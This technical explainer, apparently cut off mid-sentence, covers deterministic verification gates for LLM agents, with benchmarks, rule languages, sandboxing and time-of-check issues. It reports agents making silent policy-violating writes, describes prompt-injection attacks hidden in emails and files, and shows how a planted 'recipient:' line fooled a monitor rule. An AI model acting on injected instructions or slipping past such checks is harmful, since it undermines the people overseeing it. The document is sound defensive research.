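# Runtime verification gates for LLM agent pipelines

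## What a verification gate is and which failures it targets

A runtime verification gate is ordinary program code that inspects an action proposed by an AI agent and lets it take effect only if certain conditions hold. The agent is a large language model running in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are functions that look something up or change something. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names one function and its arguments. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats the process until the model produces a final answer. A pipeline is a set of steps or agents in which later work depends on earlier output.

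Most agents use a version of this loop called ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, object that this gives one model four jobs: choosing a strategy, choosing each action, formatting that action and judging whether the result is good enough. No component outside the loop can reject the output. A gate is such a component, and the argument for adding one rests mainly on one kind of mistake.

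### A cancellation that goes through

The standard example is the airline customer service simulation in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), which has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools, six of which write to the database, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, and one rule forbids cancelling a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking.

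In a sample conversation from the benchmark, a customer asks at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024 to cancel reservation JK9O19, a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. Policy allows the cancellation because only 21 hours have passed, so the agent correctly calls `cancel_reservation` with the reservation number, and the record's status changes to "cancelled". If the customer had booked at 6 p.m. on 12 May, 69 hours would have passed and policy would forbid the cancellation, but the tool call would be identical.

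The cancellation would also succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such tools policy-permissive. They check that the call is well formed and that the reservation exists, then make the change. Fare class and booking time appear only in the policy text, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every write. If the model misses one, the agent tells the customer the booking is cancelled, the conversation ends normally, and the log contains no error. This is a silent failure, a wrong action that executes without an error message and makes the run look successful.

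Loud failures, where the tool returns an error, need a different remedy from silent ones. In the benchmark's retail shop, the cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the stated reason is valid. A forbidden request changes nothing and returns an error, which the agent can read before trying something else. The same mistake by the same model therefore produces an error in the shop but goes unreported at the airline. A single interface can have both kinds of failure. The airline's booking tool returns an error if the payment method isn't in the customer's profile, but it accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the free allowance depends on cabin and membership tier.

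Silent failures are common on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, though the rates vary with the model and the measure. Reddy and colleagues classed 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, as silent. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that 66.3% of state-changing calls by a 26-billion-parameter open model broke policy, or 36.8% on a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, made at least one write outside the reference solution in 54 of 100 runs. This measure is broader and can include mistakes that no policy forbids.

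Checking the agent's final answer is too late to prevent any of these failures, because the answer comes after the commit, the moment an action changes the outside world. Here, the commit happens when the tool writes to the database. The answer may also be polite and true, such as "your reservation is cancelled", even if the agent should not have cancelled it. A reviewer who spotted the problem could only start a repair. Picking the best of several runs does not help either because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, a deployed agent runs once and nothing in its log marks a bad run.

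The benchmark can find the error because it compares the final database with a goal state that its makers wrote in advance, and a working airline has no such goal state. Even with a goal state, the benchmark can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can process a return without the explicit customer confirmation that policy requires and still earn full marks.

### The gate as a function

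The place to intervene is between the tool call and the commit. Reddy and colleagues define a gate formally as a function of three inputs:

`g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}`

A simplified gate for the cancellation would read:

`reject if tool_name = cancel_reservation and cabin = basic_economy and now − created_at > 24 hours`

For JK9O19 in the benchmark, the difference is 21 hours, and the gate allows the call. Moving the booking to 12 May makes the difference 69 hours, and the gate rejects the call. The short Python gate that Reddy and colleagues wrote for this tool also accounts for travel insurance and flight segments the customer has already flown.

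By definition, a gate makes no call to a language model, so its verdict depends only on its inputs. It also writes nothing, so running it cannot damage a record. When a gate rejects a call, the surrounding program skips the tool and gives the agent a structured reason in place of the tool's result, and the agent can then plan again. Where several gates apply, the program runs them in order and the first rejection stands. If no gate rejects the call, the program executes it unchanged.

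Much of a gate's effectiveness depends on the third input. In one τ²-bench task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. A model that knows the rule can still break it if it believes the customer. A gate that reads the booking time from the database doesn't depend on the customer's account. Yu and colleagues apply the same caution to the model's own claims, so their gate takes its facts only from actual tool results and what the user has typed.

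Some designs add a third verdict. The gate in *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) returns allow, revise or block, where "revise" sends the violated condition back to the model and "block" refuses the requested action. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a software framework for running agents, uses allow, prompt and deny, where "prompt" asks for confirmation. Its decision function also takes the active permission policy as an explicit fourth input, which makes it easier to see why the same call passed under one policy and failed under another. In both designs, the gate still only checks actions proposed to it. LedgerAgent's gate compares a proposed action with the recorded state, and does not choose tools, repair arguments, fetch missing records or plan.

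Tool calls are the clearest example of what a verification gate checks, but a gate can check any intermediate decision, meaning anything the agent decides before its final answer that later steps rely on. Afoud and Wu use "gate" for any deterministic check written as program logic, such as a text pattern, a membership test or a compiler. Their gates inspect plans and answers.

### Judges, self-critique, loop control and text filters

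A judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. It can run at the same point as a gate, before the commit, and the surrounding program can enforce its verdict just as strictly. Unlike a gate's verdict, a judge's comes from a second model call, so it can vary from run to run and can be wrong in consistent ways. A judge is also slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before each state-changing call, simulations took 74% longer on average, while their gate took microseconds. Judges are for questions that code cannot settle, such as Afoud and Wu's example of whether a software patch that passes its test fixes the reported problem or only satisfies the test.

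Self-critique, also called reflection, has the model review its own work. Afoud and Wu argue that a checker built from the same model shares the blind spots of the model it checks, and is least reliable in the same places. Silent failures are harder still to catch this way because no error message prompts the model to look again. Both points are plausible, but Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a reflection step, or a more forceful statement of the rules in the prompt, would have prevented the violations their gates caught. They argue that prompting cannot help when the customer has misled the model about the facts, but they leave the question open for ordinary cases.

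Loop control is easier to confuse with a gate because it is also plain code with fixed behaviour. It covers caps on the number of steps, stored results for repeated actions, and limits on how much of a tool's output enters the model's context. None of these checks whether an action is correct. The forbidden cancellation takes one call, so a step cap would not stop it. Combining loop control with gates makes it harder to measure the effect of the gates. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the versions with gates also had loop control, and Afoud and Wu concede that a rule against repeating the same action might account for much of the improvement. Other designs combine the two on purpose. Uddin and colleagues, for example, include loop prevention among the conditions their gate enforces.

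Text filters are the most familiar of these mechanisms. Llama Guard, for example, is a model that sorts prompts and responses into safety categories. Such filters check what an agent says rather than what it does, so they would pass the message confirming the wrongful cancellation. A gate on tool calls could catch the cancellation itself, but it would miss a promise of a refund that the airline does not owe, because the promise involves no tool call.

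### Runtime verification and access control

Gates for language models are new, but computer scientists worked out both halves of the idea long ago. The first half is runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the discipline of checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) credit Leucker and Schallhart with developing the framework systematically. A monitor reads a finite trace, the ordered record of events so far, and returns a verdict. A property defines a set of valid executions, and in the simplest case the monitor checks whether the observed execution belongs to that set.

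Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which determines whether every possible execution of a system belongs to the set of allowed executions. Model checking is generally much harder to compute and requires a model of the whole system. Nobody has a usable description of everything a large language model might output, so checking one run at a time is the realistic option. Ferrando (2025) notes in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that engineers can treat the language model as an opaque component and monitor only its observable behaviour.

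A gate detects violations and reacts to them, whereas runtime verification in the strict sense only detects them. Leucker and Schallhart discuss such reactions as an extension. In their example, a web server should release documents only to users who have logged in. A monitor detects the missing login, and additional code shows a login screen instead of the document. A gate follows this pattern, checking the trace as it would be if the proposed call had already run.

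A verification gate works well for rules that a single event can break for good, called safety properties. For example, one forbidden cancellation violates the rule whatever happens afterwards. A gate works badly for a rule such as "every request eventually receives a reply". As Leucker and Schallhart explain, no finite trace can settle whether this rule holds, because a missing reply may still arrive and a new request may still go unanswered.

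The second half comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Its first example is an airline whose human reservation agents may make and cancel bookings but not print passenger lists. A gate makes a narrower check. The language-model agent already has authority to cancel reservations in general, and the gate determines whether it may cancel a particular one, given what the record contains.

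Two of their other principles apply to writing a gate. They advise keeping protection mechanisms small, because ordinary use rarely exercises the improper paths, so someone has to find the errors by reading the code. They also advise basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, since a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let things through unnoticed. The simplified cancellation rule above is a prohibition and has that weakness. The cancellation gate of Reddy and colleagues takes the safer form, blocking every cancellation unless the reservation meets the conditions for one.

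### What determinism gives

A gate is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. A reviewer can read the rule itself, and someone who doubts a rejection can reproduce it by rerunning the gate on the same inputs. A tester can keep a list of calls with known correct verdicts and run the gate on them after every change. Both tests require the inputs to include everything the verdict depends on. The cancellation rule uses the current time, so nobody can reproduce its verdicts from a log that omits the time. The original JK9O19 booking, for example, passes at 3 p.m. on 15 May and fails at 7 p.m.

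A deterministic gate can still enforce a wrong rule. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn a written policy into gate rules. The policy said to authenticate the user before any action, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past the start. Another draft rule required the customer's confirmation for eight read-only tools, including one that checks flight status. Hand-written rules can be wrong too. A baggage gate by Reddy and colleagues made 42 rejections, and 40 of them were false blocks, meaning that the gate rejected writes that the reference solution makes. A faulty rule causes the same error on every matching call, which is worse for the affected customers than a judge's occasional error but easier to find and fix.

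Errors in the other direction attract less attention. As Afoud and Wu put it, a gate passes anything that is wrong in a way its condition does not express. The simplified rule covers only basic economy, so it would let the agent cancel a business-class ticket after the customer has flown the first leg. A correct rejection also does not complete the customer's task. Reddy and colleagues claim a guarantee over the blocked action, but what the agent does next still depends on the model.

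Writers on agents also use "stability" in several senses, including agreement between repeated runs, a working state that stays within bounds, and steady progress towards a goal. An agent can be stable in any of these senses and still be wrong, for example by cancelling JK9O19 against policy in every run.

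## Choosing which decisions to check and where

The cancellation gate sits directly before a database write, but the program running the agent can also run checks at other points, because everything the model reads or produces passes through that program. A gate checks only the actions that reach it, so its position matters as much as its rule.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for attaching checks to agents, defines eight positions where a check can run: startup, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output and shutdown. At each position, the program gives the check a snapshot of the run. The check stores no data of its own, so it can use earlier tool calls or the user's role only if the program includes them in the snapshot.

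### What a check can see at each point

A bad plan does no damage by itself, but its mistakes carry into every later step. A check made before the agent acts can use the request, the list of tools and the proposed steps, but no results. It can confirm that every tool exists and that no step depends on a later one, but not whether JK9O19 is a basic economy ticket, because the agent hasn't looked it up yet. In a software project, the check can also compare the plan with the existing code. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) describes a coding pipeline that validates the specification, plan and task list before generating any code, which catches invented functions and invalid file paths early. Tests on the finished code remain the final gate.

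Partial reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards a decision, is the hardest material to check because it mixes conclusions with guesses the model may drop a paragraph later. Missing an error in it does little harm as long as a later check catches the action it leads to, since reasoning alone changes nothing outside the model.

A tool call is much easier to check, because the program has its exact arguments and the current records. An error in a lookup wastes a step, but an error in a write does all its damage at once. Most work on enforcement focuses on tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, rated runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Calls that each pass a check can still produce the wrong outcome together.

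The tool's result comes back through the same program, which can check it before the model reads it. Code can test whether the tool reported an error, whether the result has the expected format and whether it concerns the reservation the agent asked for. Checking whether the result serves the purpose of the step often requires interpreting its meaning. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) uses a language model for both kinds of check, although code could check for errors and format. If a bad result gets through, the agent may treat it as fact for the rest of the run.

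In a hand-off, one agent passes its work to another, which may never see the original conversation. If it doesn't, it can't tell when the first agent has left out a condition. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) describes a case in which one multi-agent workflow lost a condition essential to the task, while another kept it by passing the evidence along. A gate can require named fields in the hand-off and compare them with the original request, if the program has kept it. Developers have to add this check themselves. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

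A check at the commit has access to the same call as before and the current state of the records. The commit is the last point at which refusing the call prevents the damage.

A check on the final answer has the most information because it can use the whole trace. For the airline agent, this check comes too late to stop a cancellation, but it can still stop a false promise. For an agent that only answers questions, it may be the most valuable check, because the answer is the agent's only product.

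### VReAct: a verifier for each level of the task

VReAct, the design by Afoud and Wu, places checks at several of these points and ties each one to a part of the task, so that a rejection also shows where to start again. It borrows from the V-model in software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. Unit tests examine the detailed design, integration tests the architecture and acceptance tests the requirements. VReAct applies the same pairing to a single run of an agent:

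| Level of the task | What it specifies | Paired verifier | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The request and a testable statement of what would satisfy it | Acceptance: checks the final answer | Return to the requirements, or decline to answer once retries run out |
| Decomposition | The subtasks, their order and the data each one passes on | Integration: checks the intermediate results together | Divide the task again, discarding only the work that followed the fault |
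| Single step | One tool, one argument and one expected type of result | Unit: checks one tool result | Repeat that step |

Each verifier runs its gates first and sends a judge only the output that passes them. A controller written in ordinary code enforces the verdicts. Each level has a fixed number of retries, so every run ends in either an accepted answer or an abstention that identifies the level at fault. Only verdicts can trigger writes to the agent's memory. Accepted results go into one store and the reasons for rejections into another, so the agent doesn't have to reread all its failed attempts.

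A question from Afoud and Wu's pilot shows why the middle level matters. It asks for the son of an Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent divided the question into four steps:

1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Guadalajara, in Mexico.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. The agent returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
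3. Find who explored the east coast of "the region" in step 2. The agent returned James Cook.
4. Find the navigator with that name. The agent kept searching until its budget ran out.

Every completed step passed its unit checks. Each result was non-empty, had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The fault was that step 3 needed a region and step 2 had supplied a person. A gate comparing those two types would have stopped the run at step 3 without a model call. Afoud and Wu specified this integration check but did not build it, and the pilot also left out the memory design.

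The pilot used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on five questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked lookups. Afoud and Wu compared five configurations over 47 runs, and most configurations went through the questions twice, for ten attempts each. The two configurations without verification, one with a planner and one without, answered none of their ten. They hit the 12-step limit every time, and when it was removed they called the same tool until the model provider cut them off. The best configuration, which had gates but no planner, answered eight of ten correctly and abstained on the other two. The second pass reproduced the first exactly, so it answered four of the five distinct questions correctly.

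The gates may not account for all of the increase from zero to eight, because the verified configurations also had loop control. The unverified agents got stuck repeating actions, and one loop-control rule returned a stored result with a warning whenever the agent repeated an action. No configuration had loop control without the gates.

The number of corrections is more informative about the gates themselves. Afoud and Wu counted a correction when a rejection led to a different answer that the verifiers then accepted. Eight of the gates' 24 rejections led to corrections, as did one of the judges' three. In that one case, a judge caught an agent submitting a literal placeholder as its answer, and Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line gate to check for this. The pilot provides little evidence about silent failures, however, because no configuration gave a wrong final answer.

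Planning made the results worse. With a planner and gates on the plan, the agent answered one question in ten. Across all the verified runs, it succeeded in one of the 12 with a plan and 12 of the 15 without one. Afoud and Wu suggest two causes. First, when four subtasks share 12 steps, each gets three, just enough to search, read and finish. Second, a wrong result from one subtask makes everything after it wrong. An integration check might fix the second problem but not the first. On short tasks like these, leaving out the plan is simpler than building a gate for it.

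### interwhen: checking the reasoning before an action

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's work while the model is still reasoning. Ordinary code can't interpret free-form reasoning, so at intervals the system starts a separate copy of the model from the unfinished text and prompts it to list the facts to check, such as the moves so far in a maze puzzle. Code then compares the moves with the map while the original model keeps writing. If a move is illegal, the system discards everything the original has written since the copy was made and resumes from that point with an explanation of the error. After five failed corrections, it gives no answer.

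For agents, the system reads the function and arguments directly from the tool call. It holds calls that write data until the check finishes, but other checks run in parallel and add almost no delay. In the benchmark's retail shop, for example, refunds for cancelled orders must go to the original payment method. When the model proposes a cancellation, the check compares the refund method with the original payment method before the tool runs.

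The best evidence for checking early comes from the puzzles. Bhat and colleagues compared a system that checked during reasoning with one that checked only finished answers, giving both the same checks and number of attempts. The system that checked during reasoning solved 97.9% of mazes, against 88.8% for the other, and 76.5% of a set of coding problems, against 64.0%. Errors in extracting the facts affected only 0.04% of maze states.

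The gains on agent tasks are larger but harder to interpret. On τ²-bench telecom tasks where the model had all the customer's information at the start, the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 32% to 88%. Checks based on the written policy alone raised it only to 42%. Most of the gain came from rules added after studying failed runs and from a small model that predicted which tool calls each task would need. The checks covered tool calls and their results rather than free-form reasoning, so these results don't show that inspecting an agent's thoughts is worthwhile.

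False alarms are the main risk of intervening early. Bhat and colleagues model reasoning as a series of steps that are either compliant or not. If a compliant step stays compliant with probability `a`, and a faulty one recovers with probability `b`, the long-run share of compliant steps is:

`b / (1 − a + b)`

Suppose that without checks `a` is 0.9 and `b` is 0.1, so the share is 50%. Feedback that raises `b` to 0.5 increases the share to 83%. But if false alarms also disrupt good reasoning and reduce `a` to 0.5, the share falls back to 50%, the same as without checks.

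### When the records change after the check

A correct verdict can go out of date within minutes. The right to cancel JK9O19 ends at 6 p.m. on 15 May. If a gate approves the call at 5:58 and the program then waits five minutes for the customer to confirm, the cancellation breaks the policy. The record can also change, for instance if a colleague edits the booking. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as a separation between the step that reads or validates the state and the later step that acts on it.

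The simplest remedy is to reread the records just before acting. An O'Reilly article on an automated trading system describes a program that does this with a tolerance for each value, abandoning a trade if the price has moved by more than 2% since the agent's snapshot or if the position has changed at all. Rereading shortens the time in which the records can change unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it. An agent working through a web browser can't eliminate it either, because browsers offer no way to check a page and act on it in one indivisible step (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

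Databases do offer one. The condition can go into the write itself:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'JK9O19'
  AND (cabin <> 'basic_economy'
       OR now() - created_at <= interval '24 hours')
```

If the condition no longer holds, the database changes nothing and the program reports a rejection.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this approach on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. In their harshest test, another program was timed to change the data between the check and the write, and 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without a separate check beforehand. Putting the condition inside the write reduced this to zero and took about 0.2 milliseconds. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check left at most 0.2% of writes unsafe. Much of the danger therefore comes from changes made while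 the model is thinking, and even a simple check afterwards removes most of that danger.

A common alternative is a version check, which refuses the write if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it. This also prevented unsafe writes, but it blocked 80% of actions that were still safe, for example when only an audit field had changed, while the condition inside the write blocked none of them. A version check also needs the program to store the version number. When Zheng and colleagues let the models supply it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

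A condition inside the write protects only the data it checks. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and none were blocked. In one, the agent deleted a file just after another job had started to depend on it. The dependency was recorded in a different table, and adding a check of that table still failed when the deletion overlapped with the write that recorded the dependency. The deletion was safe only when both operations had to take the same lock first.

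### Trying the action in a sandbox

The effects of some actions aren't clear in advance. A cancellation call includes the reservation to be canceled, but a coding agent may ask to run a script, and you can't tell from the command alone which files the script will change or where it will send data. One solution is to run the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and judge what it did.

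*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a system that works this way. Each command runs on a disposable layer over the real files, so its changes stay separate, while a proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system, translates them into simple actions such as "read", "copy" or "upload", and checks those actions against a written policy. If every action passes, the file changes become permanent and the network requests go out. Otherwise Tether discards both.

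Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report with a confidential server list, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows only the first upload, because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent overwrote it.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a language-model monitor given the same policy in its instructions, caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace and interpret. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs to reduce false blocks, so the rate on unfamiliar work could be higher. Some false blocks come from the method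 itself. For example, a text search across all folders opens secret files, and Tether has to treat those files as read by the agent.

Restoring a sandbox can't recall data already sent outside it, so an email or a payment needs a check before it goes out. For the same reason, the system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which saves a snapshot before each command and restores it after a rejection, also disables outside network access. A file sandbox is of little use for the airline agent, because the agent's important changes happen in a database and Tether doesn't yet interpret database operations. A database transaction can instead make a change provisionally and undo it if a check fails.

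### Selecting the checkpoints for an agent

Checking everything adds delay and gives false blocks more chances to occur. The choice depends mainly on whether someone can reverse a decision, how much an error costs and whether code can recognise one. A developer can work through it as follows:

1. List the decisions that later steps rely on, and mark those that change something outside the agent.
2. For each decision, ask whether anyone could undo it, and whether they would notice the error in time.
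3. Estimate the cost of an error, including the later work it would spoil, and compare it with the cost of a false block.
4. Ask whether the rule is state-decidable, meaning that code can settle it from the proposed call, the current records and the logged history.
5. Put the check at the latest point before the damage, where the most information is available. Add an earlier check only if it would save a lot of wasted work.

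For the airline agent, the procedure gives these results:

| Decision | Consequence of an error | Can code settle it? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | A wasted call, with nothing to undo | Only basic errors | No extra check |
| Accept the customer's account of the booking time | None until a write relies on it | Yes, from the record | At the write, using the record instead |
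| Cancel JK9O19 | The seat may be sold before anyone notices | Yes, from the fare, booking time, insurance and flights taken | Inside the write |
| Add checked bags | A wrong charge, which staff can correct | Yes, from the cabin and membership tier | Before the tool call |
| Promise a refund | A commitment that is hard to withdraw | Only in part | Before sending the message, with a judge |

The cancellation is the clearest case for a gate because it is costly, hard to reverse and verifiable from the records. An earlier check on the plan would add little, since the agent needs only one or two lookups before cancelling.

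The baggage rule is a weaker case for a gate because staff can correct a wrong charge. The false blocks by Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate also show how easily a check can go wrong in practice, even when code can settle the rule in principle. A developer might have this gate log its verdicts for a while before letting it reject anything.

Some decisions need to be split between a gate and a person. Suppose a customer asks to cancel because of illness, which the insurance covers. A gate can check the record and reject the request if the customer didn't buy insurance. But the record doesn't show whether the customer is ill, and the cancellation is hard to reverse, so a person should check the illness claim before the write.

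## Writing the rules that a gate enforces

Gate rules differ mainly in how much information they use. Some need only the proposed call, while others need the current records or the history of the run. A rule that uses more information can settle more questions, but it can also go wrong in more ways.

### From single arguments to whole histories

The simplest rules look only at the call. A schema check compares each argument with the types and values the tool accepts, and a range check limits numbers. The airline, for example, allows at most five passengers per reservation:

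```
reject if tool_name = book_reservation
  and count(args.passengers) > 5
```

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a checker for an in-car voice assistant that works the same way. It rejects a request to open the window `FRONT` because the tool accepts only values such as `DRIVER` and `PASSENGER`. These checks catch malformed calls, but they miss most forbidden cancellations because those calls are well formed.

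To catch those, the rule has to look up the record. The airline's full cancellation policy gives several grounds for cancelling, which a gate can combine like this:

```
r = reservations[args.reservation_id]
allow cancel_reservation only if
  no flight in r has been flown
  and (now − r.created_at <= 24 hours
       or the airline cancelled the flight
       or r.cabin = business
       or (r has insurance and it covers the reason))
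```

JK9O19 passes on the 24-hour ground, while a claim on the insurance still needs a person to check the customer's reason.

This rule is a permission, which is safer than a prohibition, including when a fact is missing. If the gate can't establish the condition, a permission makes it block the call, whereas a prohibition would let the call through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer permissions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

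Provenance rules check where a value came from. Language models sometimes invent identifiers that look real, and a gate can catch this by keeping a list of the identifiers that tools have returned:

```
reject if args.reservation_id not in ids_from_earlier_tool_results
```

The in-car checker uses this rule for destinations, so the assistant can route to `loc_lux_222378` only if an earlier search returned that identifier. The rule blocks identifiers that the model invents, but it doesn't block ones that an attacker supplies. An email is also a tool result, so an account number that an attacker writes in one has "appeared in an earlier tool result" and passes the check. A payment gate needs a narrower list, such as accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history.

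Finally, some rules depend on the order of events. An online shop might require that the agent identify the customer before changing anything:

```
reject if the tool writes data
  and no earlier event authenticated the user
```

Temporal logic gives such rules a precise notation. In its past-time form, this one reads:

`□ (write → ◆ authenticated)`

The symbol □ means "at every event" and ◆ means "now or at some earlier event". To evaluate ◆, a monitor keeps one true-or-false value, which starts as false, becomes true at the first authentication and stays true, so the monitor doesn't need to search the whole log. The table shows the formula applied to five events in the benchmark's retail shop, where a customer wants to cancel an order.

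| Event | write | authenticated | ◆ authenticated | write → ◆ authenticated | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `get_product_details` | false | false | false | true | allow |
| 2. `cancel_pending_order` | true | false | false | **false** | reject |
| 3. `find_user_id_by_email` finds the customer | false | true | true | true | allow |
| 4. `get_order_details` | false | false | true | true | allow |
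| 5. `cancel_pending_order` | true | false | true | true | allow |

The formula is true at event 1 because an "if" statement holds whenever its first part is false, and looking up a product isn't a write. Events 2 and 5 are the same call and differ only in what happened before them. Event 3 counts as authentication only because the lookup found someone, so the gate has to record tool results as well as calls.

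This formula is still too weak for a real shop, because once one customer has authenticated, it allows writes to anybody's orders. We can fix this by giving both events a variable, so that a write to customer `u`'s data requires an earlier authentication of the same `u`. First-order temporal logic supports such variables, and its metric version adds time limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that allows a data export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. In its log, the user consents at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports data at hours 12, 48 and 60, so only the export at hour 48 breaks the rule.

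Confirmations are harder, because one "yes" shouldn't authorise every write that follows. In the gate built by Yu and colleagues, each confirmation covers only one attempted write. This is safe but can block a legitimate retry. In one logged conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a data format error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer hadn't confirmed again. The agent then apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the conversation to a human instead of asking for another confirmation.

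### AgentSpec's common format

Early gates were mostly custom code. In 2025, Wang, Poskitt and Sun proposed AgentSpec, a small language that gives every rule the same three parts. A trigger names the event that activates the rule, a set of predicates states the conditions to test, and an enforcement says what to do if they hold. The simplified cancellation rule would look roughly like this:

```
rule @late_basic_economy_cancellation
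trigger cancel_reservation
check   is_basic_economy
        booked_over_24_hours_ago
enforce stop
end
```

A rule can stop the action, require the user to inspect it, run a different action, or prompt the language model to re-examine its decision. The last option depends on the model's judgement, so a rule that uses it doesn't guarantee the same outcome every time.

The format makes rules easy to read and review, but most of the work is in the predicates, because someone has to write the code behind `is_basic_economy` and make sure it reads the right field. Language models can draft the rules, with mixed results. According to Yu and colleagues, model-written AgentSpec rules for robots reached 95.56% precision but only 70.96% recall, meaning they were nearly always right when they fired but missed about three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

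### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested whether a few general history rules could catch attacks across many applications. They used runs that other researchers had recorded rather than running an agent themselves. They converted the tool calls into events and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Another 483 came from STAC, whose attacks reach a harmful action through a series of innocent-looking calls.

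Five rules of the same form each require an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device. The rules fired on 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and on 71.8% of the STAC attacks. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%.

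The rules also fired on 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. They fired on 79.2% of the banking runs in that set, because a banking assistant often makes payments. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this broad can select runs for human review but can't serve as gates.

The results provide little evidence about the value of temporal logic, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval. The condition "approved earlier" was therefore always false, and the rules fired on every risky action. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything, and better logging couldn't have fixed this. In τ-bench, the customer can answer the agent, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained permission before a write.

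The recordings also lacked timestamps and the data from before and after each call, so they could not be used to test any rule with a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after and level of trust.

Where the recordings did contain useful history, more specific rules worked better. A banking rule that fired only on payments to unknown accounts reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, but the pattern held across other models. In 700 harmless runs, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

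The narrower rule was also easy to fool. It treated an account as known if the account number had appeared after a label such as "recipient:" in earlier text. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one such line with the attacker's account number, the rule stopped firing on 94% of the banking attacks it had caught. A similar rule for email recipients failed on 99%. They fixed both rules by accepting a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. The weak and strong versions gave identical results on ordinary runs, so a developer who tested only on those would have no reason to prefer the strong one.

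The stronger rule still relies on the tool that answers the lookup. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around rules of this type by sending the victim a small payment, which would put the attacker's account in the genuine transaction history.

The first version of the monitor counted any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, because "ack" is short for "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains those letters, so 595 calls to tools such as `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals and kept every later rule in those runs from firing. An explicit list that assigns each tool to a category takes longer to write but avoids these false matches.

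### Compiling a written policy

The airline's rules begin as a document written for people. Reddy and colleagues turned parts of it into four gates by hand, while NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to produce the rules and ordinary code to check them. It has four passes:

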